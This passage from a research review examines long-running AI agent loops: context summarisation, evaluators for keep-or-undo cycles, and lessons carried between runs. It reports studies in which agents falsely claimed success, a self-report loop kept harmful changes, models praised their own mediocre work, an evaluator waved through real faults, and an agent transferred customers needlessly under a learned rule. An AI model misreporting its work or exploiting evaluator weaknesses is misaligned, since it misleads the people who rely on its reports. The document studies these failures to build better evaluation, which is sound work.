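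Shortening the history can also backfire. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine mostly older models tasks such as tracking several account balances. As the number of steps grew, success fell faster when the models saw only recent turns and some carried state than when they saw the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. But the shortened version also removed the models' earlier reasoning, so the experiment doesn't test length alone. Sinha and colleagues found that keeping only recent turns helped on a task where the model needed only the latest total from earlier turns.

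Belcak and colleagues provide the best evidence on newer models. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5 on six sets of long tasks, including software repair and customer service, and forced a summary whenever the conversation neared a token limit, which they set between 8,000 and 48,000. Compared with keeping the full history, scores changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points, and most changes were small. However, some of these were weak tests of summarization. In software repair, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's full-history conversations never passed 18,000 tokens, so most would have needed no summary at the 48,000 limit.

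In a second, much stricter test, the agent could take only one action before it had to update a written description of the state and start a new conversation. On the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 scored 70.2%, compared with 70.0% with its full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.4%, compared with 84.4%. For tasks like these, strong models can evidently write down nearly everything they need. The result may not hold for a run of several hundred cycles, where a detail from the first day can matter on the third.

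A harness can help the agent recover lost information. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps a complete log of events outside the window, so that the agent can reread what happened before a particular action. The agent still has to realise that it needs to look something up, but the harness can supply a few important values itself. In another of Serval's experiments, an error in the running count persisted in all 20 runs, but a reminder of the true count before every record corrected it within two steps. But when Serval instead repeated all the rules before every record, the model made mistakes in recognising repeats within 25 steps in every run.

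### What Anthropic added and then removed

*Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, November 2025) compares long tasks to a software project where engineers work in shifts and each arrives with no memory of the previous shift. According to Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of the post, agents failed in two main ways. They tried to build a whole application at once and ran out of context with it half finished, or they declared the job done too early. Anthropic added an initialiser, a first session with its own prompt. It turns the request into a list of more than 200 features and creates a progress file, a Git repository and a script that sets up the project. Later sessions work much like passes of a Ralph loop, but each also reads the progress file and Git history at the start, records in the list whether its feature passes its tests,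 and updates the progress file for the next session.

The list gives each session a manageable task and makes it harder for the agent to call the job finished while some features still fail. According to AI Engineer's account of a talk on the method, Anthropic's team stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it.

The harness also had to account for Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapping up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety". In a later post on building applications with several agents, Anthropic reports that compaction alone wasn't enough, so context resets became essential. But the resets made the harness slower and more complex, and used more tokens.

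Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the habit of wrapping up early, so Anthropic dropped the resets and let the agent work in one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped making the agent work on one feature at a time. The agent that built a music program ran coherently for more than two hours, though a separate evaluator still found missing features. Neither of Anthropic's later posts measures how often the early wrap-up occurred. A remedy for a weakness that a new model doesn't have only adds overhead, and *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

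### What a larger window can't supply

If a context window had no limit and a model could use everything in it equally well, the web-shop agent would still have the payment upgrade and the owner's rule in its prompt at cycle 500. But the next run would start with an empty window unless the harness had saved something.

A complete record also doesn't show which actions were good. BabyAGI's agent could have kept every word of its weather research and still reported the same invented temperatures each time, without contradicting itself. An agent that has tried twenty ways to speed up a website needs a measurement or a sound judgement of each result to know which ones worked. If it recorded a failure as a success, a larger context window would only preserve the mistake for longer.

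## Who judges whether a cycle made progress

A loop that keeps good changes and undoes bad ones has to tell them apart. In autoresearch, a fixed program calculates a score after every experiment. Many other loops rely on the agent's opinion of its own work, or on a second model that reads what the agent did.

The argument against trusting the agent is that a loop can select better changes only if its evaluator's verdicts depend on the true results, and an agent's report on its own work often depends on them very little. A loop that keeps whatever the agent calls progress will therefore keep harmful changes along with useful ones, and may end the run in a worse state than it was in halfway through. The claim about agents' reports needs the most care, because newer models are better at finding their own mistakes than the models of 2023 were.

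### What a verdict is worth

Suppose a share q of an agent's changes really help. The evaluator accepts a helpful change with probability t, and a useless or harmful one with probability f. Among the changes it accepts, the share that help is

tq / (tq + f(1 − q))

With q = 0.4, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, 86% of the accepted changes help. If f rises to 0.5, only 55% do. If t and f are equal, the formula reduces to q, so the accepted changes are no better than the agent's changes in general. This happens when the evaluator accepts every change or accepts changes at random.

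Such a loop can still improve. If a helpful change gains g on average and any other change loses l, the expected gain per cycle is tqg − f(1 − q)l. Even a loop that accepts everything improves as long as the agent's changes do more good than harm on average. That is likely at the start of a run, when there are obvious faults to fix, and less likely once the agent has fixed them.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses the same two rates to calculate how likely repeated attempts at one task are to end in a correct result. The agent in the earlier example has a 10% chance of success per attempt and succeeds at least once in twenty attempts 88% of the time. If the evaluator accepts 90% of correct results and 10% of wrong ones, and the program stops at the first accepted result, the chance of ending with a correct result is 49% after twenty attempts and can't rise above 50% however long the program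 runs. This is because the agent produces nine wrong results for every correct one, so accepting 10% of the wrong results lets through as many of them as correct ones.

An agent that resubmits the same bad change also gets several chances to have it accepted. In an example from *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), an evaluator accepts a particular bad change a quarter of the time. Over three independent tries, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64, or about 58%. The odds may be worse in a loop, because the agent sees past verdicts and can adapt to them. According to *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026), such an agent can find changes that exploit the evaluator's weaknesses, even if the evaluator is reliable on any single case. Mistakes can also accumulate. *NOVA* (2026) describes how wrongly accepted results enter the retained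 material and influence what the system produces next.

A judge can't reliably pick the better result if its evidence doesn't distinguish good results from bad ones, however carefully it reads that evidence. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measures the losses from poor use of evidence and from missing evidence separately. In its experiments, a small coding model wrote up to 500 programs for each task, and a selection method chose among them using model-written tests. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, at least one program was correct for about 80% of the tasks. CodeT, an existing selection method, picked a correct program for 54.7%, and the best possible use of the same test results would have raised that to 61.7%. The remaining gap of 18.6 percentage points arose because correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on the tests.

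### Models that check their own answers

In 2023 several research groups reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising and revising them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of these gains depended on outside help. In the earlier experiments, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revisions once they matched, so the model could not spoil a correct answer. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, one round of revision lowered accuracy to 38.1%. The drop was usually smaller. On school maths, GPT-3.5 lost less than a point and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5%.

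Another reported gain came from a poor first prompt. On a writing task with set requirements, revision had raised scores from 44 to 67, but the revision prompt explained the requirements better than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

Later studies are more favourable to self-correction, at least for some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had several newer models revise their own answers without outside feedback. The largest gains came on logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, where revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. The models turned a correct answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of these puzzles, compared with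 up to 13.25% of questions in tests of difficult reasoning and expert knowledge. In the word game Codenames, which has no single right answer to check against, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and scored worse as a result.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows how the same habit of revising can help one model and harm another. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of correct answers that it spoils. Then

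change in accuracy = (1 − A)R − AH

When Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers on a reading test, it corrected 35% of the wrong ones and spoiled 5.4% of the correct ones. But 89% of its first answers were correct, so it spoiled more answers (159) than it corrected (122). At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if less than about 87% of the first answers are correct. The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% on school maths and gained 25.5 points from revision, even though it spoiled 19% of its correct answers. Across 29 models and three tests, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations.

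The same arithmetic probably applies to a long-running loop. An agent that can't tell the good parts of a project from the bad ones can do little damage by changing them early in a run, but it can do far more once most of the project works.

### Agents that report success

A model can check a logic puzzle from the text alone, but checking a customer-service agent's claim that it issued a refund requires the payment database. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared such claims with the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In the airline and retail tasks, they claimed success in just under half of the failures.

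The share of failures in which the agent falsely claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model tended to reason about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the rate was only 3%. Advani treats independent checking as a hypothesis for the lower rate, because the telecom tasks may also differ in other ways.

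In these reports, the agents admitted failure in 44% of the failed conversations. A loop could act on those admissions, but it would need another way to catch the false claims.

Asking a second model didn't solve the problem. Advani had five models judge a sample of the conversations and measured how often each judge rated a false claim of success as more suspicious than a true one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64, and giving it the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to trust confident closing messages, which the agents wrote whether or not they had succeeded. A simple statistical classifier, trained on conversations with known outcomes, scored 0.83 on new tasks, so the conversations contained clues that the judges had missed.

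Judges can do much better when they see more of the result. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested models that judged phone-operating agents partly from screenshots. The best judge on each of five sets of tasks was right in 88% to 95% of cases. Some errors occurred because a change didn't show on the screen, such as when an item was deleted from a database.

### Three evaluators for a signup page

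All these studies compare verdicts with known outcomes after the work is done. In a loop, a verdict also determines what the agent builds on next. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this effect by giving the same agent the same job under three different evaluators.

The agent had to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. It could change the landing page, the signup steps and the marketing text. A program simulated the visitors and used four properties of the site to calculate how many signed up: whether the page had a clear call to action (such as a signup button), how large it was, how many steps signup took and how long the text was. The program used the same random numbers throughout a run, so a harmful change couldn't look like an improvement by chance.

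The agent could not reach this program, which ran on a separate network. Before each run, the researchers checked that the agent had no route to it. They also hid a secret string there and searched the agent's output for the string in every cycle, but never found it.

Each cycle followed the keep-or-undo rule, but the three evaluators based their decisions on different evidence:

- **Self-report:** the agent's own account of the change. If the agent had edited files and explained why the edit would help, the loop kept it.
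- **Model judge:** a stronger model that read the agent's summary, all the files, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to demand evidence and reject by default, and warned that decorative edits could bloat the page and put visitors off.
- **Outside measurement:** the number of simulated signups. The loop kept a change only if signups rose.

Park and Choi ran each version three times for six cycles each time, or 54 cycles in total. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but signups did not rise in 56% of them. The loop therefore could not use the agent's claims to tell good changes from bad.

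The site started with an average of 33.3 signups. The last two columns below are averages over three runs.

| Evaluator | Helpful changes accepted | Other changes accepted | Best signups reached | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Model judge | 5 of 8 | 4 of 10 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside measurement | 8 of 8 | 0 of 10 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

One of the self-report runs shows how the losses happened. In the first cycle, the agent removed two steps from the signup process, and signups went from 33 to 47. It then rewrote the landing page with a headline about the product's benefits and a clear call to action, which brought signups to 95. Removing a verification step raised them to 104.

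Once the obvious faults were gone, the agent turned to standard marketing advice. It added text above the signup button about other people using the product, and signups fell by 6. Adding an email field to the landing page lowered them by 1 more, and adding a customer's testimonial lowered them by another 6. The agent described each change as an improvement, and the loop kept them all. The run ended at 91 signups. If the loop had undone those three changes, it would have stayed at 104.

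The other two self-report runs also lost part of their gains. On average, the final result was 19% below the best one, though still more than twice the starting result. The loop drifted only after large early gains, which even an uncritical evaluator could safely accept.

### Where the stronger judge went wrong

The model judge did better than self-report. Under this judge, 44% of the agent's proposals helped, and 56% of the accepted ones did. But the judge also accepted some proposals that didn't help and rejected some that did, so making it stricter would not have been enough.

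It accepted a restyled top section with a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier. The new section made the page larger, and signups fell by 23. It also accepted a short passage about other users, which lowered signups by 10. It rejected two rewrites over suspected broken links, although they would have added 15 and 16 signups.

Park and Choi argue that the judge lacked information, not ability. It could read the page and work out its size, but it had no way to tell how strongly these visitors would react to size. To test this, they gave the same judge a task where it could see everything that counted. The site now had to meet five requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge made no mistakes. In the loop that relied on self-report, half of the changes it kept still achieved nothing.

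An accident in an earlier version of the experiment suggests the same conclusion. The harness had cut off part of the judge's input, and 17% of the changes the judge accepted on this second task were useless. After Park and Choi gave the judge the full files, the exact edits and its earlier verdicts, the figure dropped to zero.

The explanation fits this experiment but not every case. Advani's judges missed clues that were in the conversations, so part of their problem was skill. Park and Choi also didn't try giving the judge the measured results of earlier changes. A judge shown that longer pages had lost signups might have caught some of the later mistakes.

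The outside evaluator may also have helped by telling the agent how many signups each change had gained or lost. To test this, Park and Choi ran another version in which the agent learned only whether the loop had accepted its change. The three runs ended at 122, 104 and 104 signups, an average of 110.0. With the numbers, they had ended at 130, 117 and 92, an average of 113.0, so the ranges overlap. Most of the benefit seems to have come from undoing harmful changes, though three runs are too few to rule out a smaller benefit from the numbers. The paper is inconsistent about whether the numbers improved the agent's proposals. Its main results give the same share of unhelpful proposals under all three evaluators, but a later passage says the share fell when the agent received the measurements.

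### How far the experiment can be trusted

Park and Choi call their study a pilot. It used one agent model, one judge model and one open-ended task, with three runs per evaluator. The order of the final results could well change with more runs.

Some of the results follow from the design. The outside evaluator kept a change only if signups rose, so it could not accept a useless one, and its runs could not end below their best result. Signups also decided which loop had done best. The informative findings are the model judge's error rates and how they changed when the judge could see what counted.

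Park and Choi also chose how the simulated visitors would react. If testimonials had attracted these visitors, the agent's later changes would have helped, and self-report would have looked much better. To support their choice, they cite research on real websites in which, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to help. So plausible changes probably often fail, but we can't tell from this research how large the effect would be elsewhere.

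The researchers also changed one definition after writing the first plan for the study. The plan counted an accepted change as a mistake only if its effect was exactly zero. Under that definition, no evaluator made a mistake on the signup task, because every unhelpful change that the self-report and judge loops accepted did harm. The new definition also counts harmful changes. It is more sensible, and the paper reports both versions, but the researchers had not formally fixed their plan before collecting the data.

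The most awkward result concerns email verification. Removing it raised signups, so the outside evaluator's rule rewarded the change. When the model judge rejected such a change on the grounds that it would only add unverified signups, the study counted the rejection as a mistake. Many website owners would agree with the judge. The evaluator accurately measured the rise in signups but did not measure whether those signups were worth having.

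The study grew out of a case in which a company ran an agent on a consumer website for about six weeks and 61 cycles. The loop judged its own progress by whether a cycle had produced a new way of analysing the business, and it accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated. Over the same period, visits, signups, payments and search listings stayed at zero or didn't grow. The agent noticed this, but the loop could count that observation as another new analysis. After the company required outside evidence of results, the agent switched from analysis to releasing changes in its next cycles. This is one anonymous case without a comparison, so something else may have contributed to the switch.

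### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

Website design is harder to measure than signups, because much of it is a matter of taste. Asked by Anthropic to judge its own designs, Claude praised work that a person would have found mediocre. An Anthropic engineer therefore split the job between a generator, which was a language model that made the design, and an evaluator, which criticised it. The evaluator, also a language model, was still inclined to be generous, but the engineer found it much easier to make the evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

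Whether a design is beautiful was too imprecise a question for the evaluator, so the engineer gave it criteria for overall design, originality, technical execution and ease of use, and examples with detailed scores. The evaluator could open the live page in a browser and use it before writing a critique. The generator then revised the page, usually for 5 to 15 rounds.

Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The designs also tended to grow more complicated as the generator responded to criticism. A loop like this should therefore save every version so that a person can go back to an earlier one. Even the first designs were better than those made without the criteria, which suggests that part of the gain came from telling the generator what to aim for.

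For whole applications, the engineer added an agreement about what "done" meant. Before writing any code, the generator proposed what it would build and how to check it, and the two agents revised the proposal until they agreed. In a program for making video games, the agreement for one stage had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The evaluator then clicked through the running program to test it against the criteria. It could see what mattered much better than the judge of the signup page could, because clicking a button shows whether it works.

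The evaluator was still a poor tester at first. Anthropic reports that it found real faults, then reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious uses of a feature. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt, repeating this several times before its judgements were reasonable. The evaluator improved because a person checked its verdicts against something outside the loop.

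With the full set of agents, Claude Opus 4.5 built a game maker whose games could be played. The same model working alone cost less than a twentieth as much, but the games from its game maker didn't respond to the player. This compares only two runs, and the larger system also had an agent that wrote a detailed plan, so the improvement can't be credited to the evaluator alone.

The more capable Opus 4.6 needed less checking. The engineer moved the evaluator to the end of the build and concluded that it was unnecessary for tasks the model could already do reliably, though it remained useful on harder ones. In the earlier music program, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound. But Claude can't hear, so its feedback was less useful for judging the quality of the music.

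### Good judgement without improvement

Accurate verdicts can improve a loop directly if a program uses them to keep or undo changes. If the agent has to learn from its own verdicts, it must also be able to apply them. *S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested the connection between accurate verdicts and improvement with seven models and seven text-based games, including Snake, Tetris and Minesweeper.

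During practice, the model chose each move and estimated the score it would earn. A program calculated the true score, but the model didn't see it. The model carried its experience into later games, either as a full history with its own score estimates or as a summary it wrote. After every three practice games, the researchers tested it on new games, mostly under harder conditions.

Across 116,117 moves, the models' estimates agreed with the program on whether a move had earned a reward 50% of the time in a chess-like task and 88% of the time in *Plants vs. Zombies*. Even 88% is less impressive than it looks, because many moves earned nothing and a model could often be right by predicting no reward. In the chess-like task, which required the exact positions of several pieces, the models expected a reward they didn't get on 37% of moves. They also did poorly in a game of trust, where the result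 depended on an opponent's hidden strategy.

Shi and colleagues then checked whether more accurate judgement during practice led to larger gains in the next test. They found practically no correlation (−0.01), but each test had only three games, so a few lucky ones could hide a real connection. The loop also used the scores only as notes for the model to learn from, never to keep or undo anything, and a model can record a failure correctly and still draw the wrong lesson from it.

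### When a model judge is enough

A model judge is a reasonable choice when it can see everything the verdict depends on, such as a list of required features or a program it can open and use. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* describes one such check, Claude Code's /goal command, which lets the user set a condition for finishing. Each time the agent tries to stop, a separate model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work if it isn't met. This should work for a condition such as "every product page lists a price and a delivery time". If a simple program can check the condition, it is usually the better choice, because it applies the same rule every time and can't be swayed by a confident message.

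A condition such as "the new product pages sell better" depends on what customers buy, so a judge can't confirm it by finding the pages clear and persuasive. To check refunds, payments or search rankings, the evaluator likewise needs access to the records themselves, not just the agent's account of them. For matters of taste, a judge can stand in for a person if that person keeps checking a sample of its verdicts.

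Before relying on a judge, the owner of a loop can test it on, say, fifty past changes whose results are known but hidden from the judge, and count how many helpful and unhelpful changes it accepts. A judge that accepts 80% of the helpful changes and 75% of the unhelpful ones adds almost no information, however good its explanations are.

Outside measurement has its own problems, because real results are slower and noisier than Park and Choi's simulated signups. A shop with 400 visitors a day, 5% of whom buy something, gets about 20 orders a day, and chance commonly moves that number up or down by four or more. A change that raises the share of buyers to 5.5% adds only two orders a day, so the loop can't detect it in a day. If the loop keeps every change that is followed by a good day, it will be choosing changes mostly by luck. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out the same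 danger for agents that edit their own instructions and keep any edit that raises an average test score. Such an edit can also make the agent fail tasks it could already do.

A loop can combine the two kinds of evaluator when measurement takes a lot of resources. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* describes SIFT, a system in which a model compares candidate changes and picks the most promising for a full test. If the model judges wrongly, the loop wastes a test or misses a good idea, but a harmful change can't go into use unless the test also fails to catch it.

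## Carrying lessons from one run to the next

A verdict on one run helps the next only if the agent or its harness saves something the next run can use. The simplest thing to save is the trajectory, the full record of what the agent saw and did. But trajectories are long and most of their detail won't matter again, so many systems have a model read them and write short lessons, which go into the carried state instead.

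### How a good lesson turned bad

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, describe a case where a model understood a mistake correctly and still wrote a harmful rule. The agent was looking for a 1080p surveillance camera under $50 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. According to its instructions, it had to click "Back to Search" on a page of results before starting a new search. These are the steps from experience to rule, and from rule to action:

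1. Record the trajectory. The agent searched for a security camera and got a page of results. It tried another search from that page, and the shop replied "Invalid action!" It then clicked "Back to Search", which worked.
2. Interpret it. A model read the record and noticed that the second search had failed.
3. Assign credit or blame. The model correctly blamed the missing click.
4. Write a rule. The model wrote that on a results page, the action "MUST be click[Back to Search]", and that this always applied.
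5. Retrieve the rule. On a later shopping task, the harness adds it to the prompt.
6. Apply it. An agent that obeys the rule goes back from every results page, so it can never open a product, let alone buy one.

Zhao and colleagues document the first four steps, and the last two are what would happen if an agent followed the rule literally. The model dropped the condition when it wrote the rule down, so "go back before a new search" became "always go back". Even a correct rule would have added little, because the agent's instructions already contained it.

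### Reflections, programs and strategies

Agents began to save lessons like this in spring 2023, when BabyAGI appeared. In *Reflexion*, the agent turned the feedback from an attempt into a short written reflection, which the harness added to the prompt for the next attempt. The agent was tested in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents find and use objects through text commands. After 12 rounds, its success rate was 22 percentage points above strong baselines. But the agent was retrying the same tasks, so the gain doesn't measure how well it would do on new ones.

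The agent in *Voyager* (2023) saved programs instead. It played Minecraft by writing code, corrected the code using error messages and feedback from the game, and stored the resulting skills in a library. In a new Minecraft world, it used the library to solve tasks it hadn't seen before. This is much closer to a rise in V, the expected score on held-out tasks. Mistakes in code are also easier to notice than mistakes in written advice, because a faulty program often stops with an error message.

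*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) returned to written lessons but tried to make them more general. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes several lessons, which are strategies if it succeeded and warnings if it failed. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the reasoning behind it. Before a new task, the harness finds the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the prompt.

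Ouyang and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on working websites such as a shop and a forum. The lessons raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3%. The agent attempted each task once, so extra attempts can't explain the gain. However, lessons about a website may have helped mainly because later tasks used the same site.

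Lessons from failures also helped. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. The judge was right about only 72.7% of outcomes, but the results hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. A wrong verdict probably does less damage here than in a keep-or-undo loop, because it affects only how the model reads a record that may still contain useful details.

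### Repairing a failure without learning from it

An agent that faces a new and very hard job may have no successes to learn from. To find out what an agent can learn from failures alone, Zhao and colleagues collected tasks that each model had failed in all three attempts. The agent then worked through them one by one, starting with no stored lessons and learning only from the tasks it failed again. It could see how the website or household responded to its actions, but it was never given a score or a correct answer, or told that it had failed.

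They compared three methods. ReasoningBank added lessons to a growing collection. SkillOpt revised a single document of instructions and kept an edit only if it raised the score on a separate set of tasks, although the model never saw those scores. Evo-Harness separated general strategies from procedures for particular kinds of task, and after each batch a model decided which lessons to add, merge or discard. The tasks came from ALFWorld, WebShop, a corrected version of WebArena, and τ²-Bench-Verified, which simulates customer service. They tested ten models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though not every model with every method.

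After each update, the agent retried the tasks it was based on once. On the WebArena sites, between 3.5% and 15.4% of these retries succeeded. Some of these successes were probably luck. The agent had already failed each task four times, but a task with a 10% chance of success fails four times in a row 66% of the time.

On new tasks, the lessons usually made little difference or made results worse. The smallest Qwen3.5 model's successes on 27 held-out forum tasks fell from 7 to 2. In WebShop, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score with Evo-Harness fell from 31.1% to 23.8%. Some scores improved, however. With SkillOpt, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's WebShop score rose from 21.6% to 32.2%.

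To test whether the agents just needed more experience, Zhao and colleagues extended the ALFWorld run to 800 tasks for three models, again choosing only tasks that that model had failed three times. The agents still repaired some failures, but their scores on new tasks did not keep rising. Qwen3.5-27B got worse with Evo-Harness, and the smallest model levelled off with SkillOpt.

### Where the lessons went wrong

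Three annotators compared the agents' lessons with the trajectories behind them and found four kinds of error. One update could contain several errors. The ranges below cover 11 combinations of model, method and environment. The last two columns compare two models that both used Evo-Harness in ALFWorld.

| Error | Share of updates, all combinations | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a harmful step as a success | 19.7–43.8% | 29.9% | 21.2% |
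| Blaming the wrong cause | 24.6–53.2% | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| Distorting a lesson while writing it down | 19.5–35.1% | 31.5% | 25.7% |
| Writing an instruction that can cause new failures | 23.0–43.2% | 36.2% | 23.9% |

The stronger model made fewer errors in most comparisons, but it still blamed the wrong cause in almost a third of its ALFWorld updates.

One ALFWorld agent had 30 steps to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It used 20 of them on ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, and left it there to look for a lamp. It ran out of steps before finding one. In the lesson it stored, the agent praised its search as systematic and advised future agents to finish one type of container before starting another.

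In the customer-service simulation, a lesson from one failed call made later calls worse. The lesson was to transfer the call to a human if a customer can't find a setting after three explanations. On a later call, a customer asked which buttons to press. The agent was about to explain, but then cited the lesson and transferred the customer, leaving six required actions undone. On another call, the agent confused the customer by describing internal commands as if they were items in the phone's menu, then used that confusion as grounds for a transfer. Zhao and colleagues didn't rerun these calls without the lesson, so they can't tell whether the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

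Removing false lessons did not usually make the remaining ones useful on new tasks. In five combinations of model, method and environment, Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had checked and found correct. The agents then repaired slightly more of their old failures in all five. But on new tasks, four of the five scored no better than an agent with no lessons, and some scored worse. Many of the correct lessons were tied to particular steps in the original task, so they were little help elsewhere.

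### What successes add

Qwen3.5-27B improved more on new tasks when it learned from successes. A mixture of successes and failures also helped, though generally less. Zhao and colleagues argue that a failure can show what went wrong, while a success provides a complete sequence of actions that works. This fits Ouyang and colleagues' finding that failures helped an agent that already had successes to compare them with.

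However, the successes came from tasks the model had completed in all three attempts, while the failures came from tasks it could not do. So the advantage may come partly from learning on easier tasks.

Two other tests used only the hard tasks and gave the model more information about its failures. In one, it received the official verdict, which in customer service sometimes listed the actions it should have taken. In the other, it had ten more turns in the environment to investigate what had gone wrong. Both helped on new tasks, but generally less than successes did, and allowing twenty turns instead of ten added little.

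### When a deleted mistake comes back

A harness can delete a bad lesson, but the trajectories that the lesson influenced remain. Suppose the shopping agent follows "always go back" for ten tasks before its owner deletes the rule. Its records now show it going back after every search, and a model that reads them may write the same rule again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

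Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, is to keep the trajectories and their outcomes but write fresh advice for each task:

1. Look up as many as ten similar past tasks, with their results and the way the agent used its experience on each.
2. Choose one of four ways to use experience this time: show the old records unchanged, extract patterns of action from successes, build a plan from successes, or write warnings from failures.
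3. Retrieve up to five suitable trajectories and have the model write the advice, unless the agent is using the records unchanged.
4. Carry out the task with this material in the prompt.
5. Save the new trajectory and its outcome, and throw the advice away.

In step 2, the program normally picks the option with the highest value of

r + c√(log N / n)

Here r is the option's average reward on the similar tasks, with more weight on the closest and most recent ones and a small deduction for extra model calls. N is the number of past tasks the program looked up, and n is how many of them used this option. The second term favours options the agent has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly.

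Wang and colleagues tested three models in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science tasks. After ten rounds of learning, they froze the memory and measured success on held-out tasks. These are the averages over the nine combinations:

| What the agent keeps | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Lessons and trajectories | 49.3% |
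| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Trajectories, with temporary advice for each task | 59.9% |

Agents with stored lessons scored higher on average than agents with no memory. Agents given plain trajectories did better still, and adding lessons to the trajectories lowered the score. Unlike the agents in Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, these agents could learn from successes and knew the outcomes.

Anti-Persistence differs from the other methods in several ways, so Wang and colleagues also ran a version that wrote the same kind of advice but stored it for later tasks. Discarding the advice worked better in all four combinations they tried. The gain was 3.3 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next in ALFWorld, where it already succeeded more than 90% of the time, and 28 points for the weaker Llama 4 Scout. This comparison isolates the effect of storing advice but doesn't show what causes it. Old advice could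 mislead an agent directly, without any error reproducing itself.

The evidence that bad lessons lead to more bad lessons is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged lessons whose use was associated with lower success. They then traced each newer lesson's ancestors, the lessons that had been in the prompt when the agent produced the trajectories it was drawn from. In most of the six combinations they examined, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged too. But hard tasks could explain this, because they lower success for old and new lessons alike.

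They also had GPT-5.5 check each new lesson before storing it. In WebShop, this raised the lessons-only agent's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, so lessons that a strong model approves can evidently still hurt performance.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, also store written lessons, but only after trying them out. Their method treats a lesson as a hypothesis:

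1. After a task, a model proposes up to three lessons. Each must include the condition under which it applies, the change in behaviour, the expected effect and a way to check the result.
2. The harness adds one lesson temporarily.
3. The agent attempts three groups of test tasks with and without the lesson: 8 where it should help, 16 chosen to make it misfire, and 16 that the agent can already do.
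4. The harness stores the lesson if it passes all three tests.
5. If the lesson helps but misfires in a recognisable kind of situation, the program narrows its condition once and repeats the tests. Otherwise, it rejects the lesson.
6. The harness keeps monitoring stored lessons and stops using any that fail too often.

On a scale from 0 to 1, let Δ be the score on a test task with the lesson minus the score without it. To pass, a lesson must meet these conditions:

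- average Δ on the tasks where it should help ≥ 0.03
- share of misfire tests that it fails ≤ 0.05
- average loss on tasks the agent can already do ≤ 0.01

With 16 misfire tests, one failure is already 6.25%, so a single failure is enough to block a lesson.

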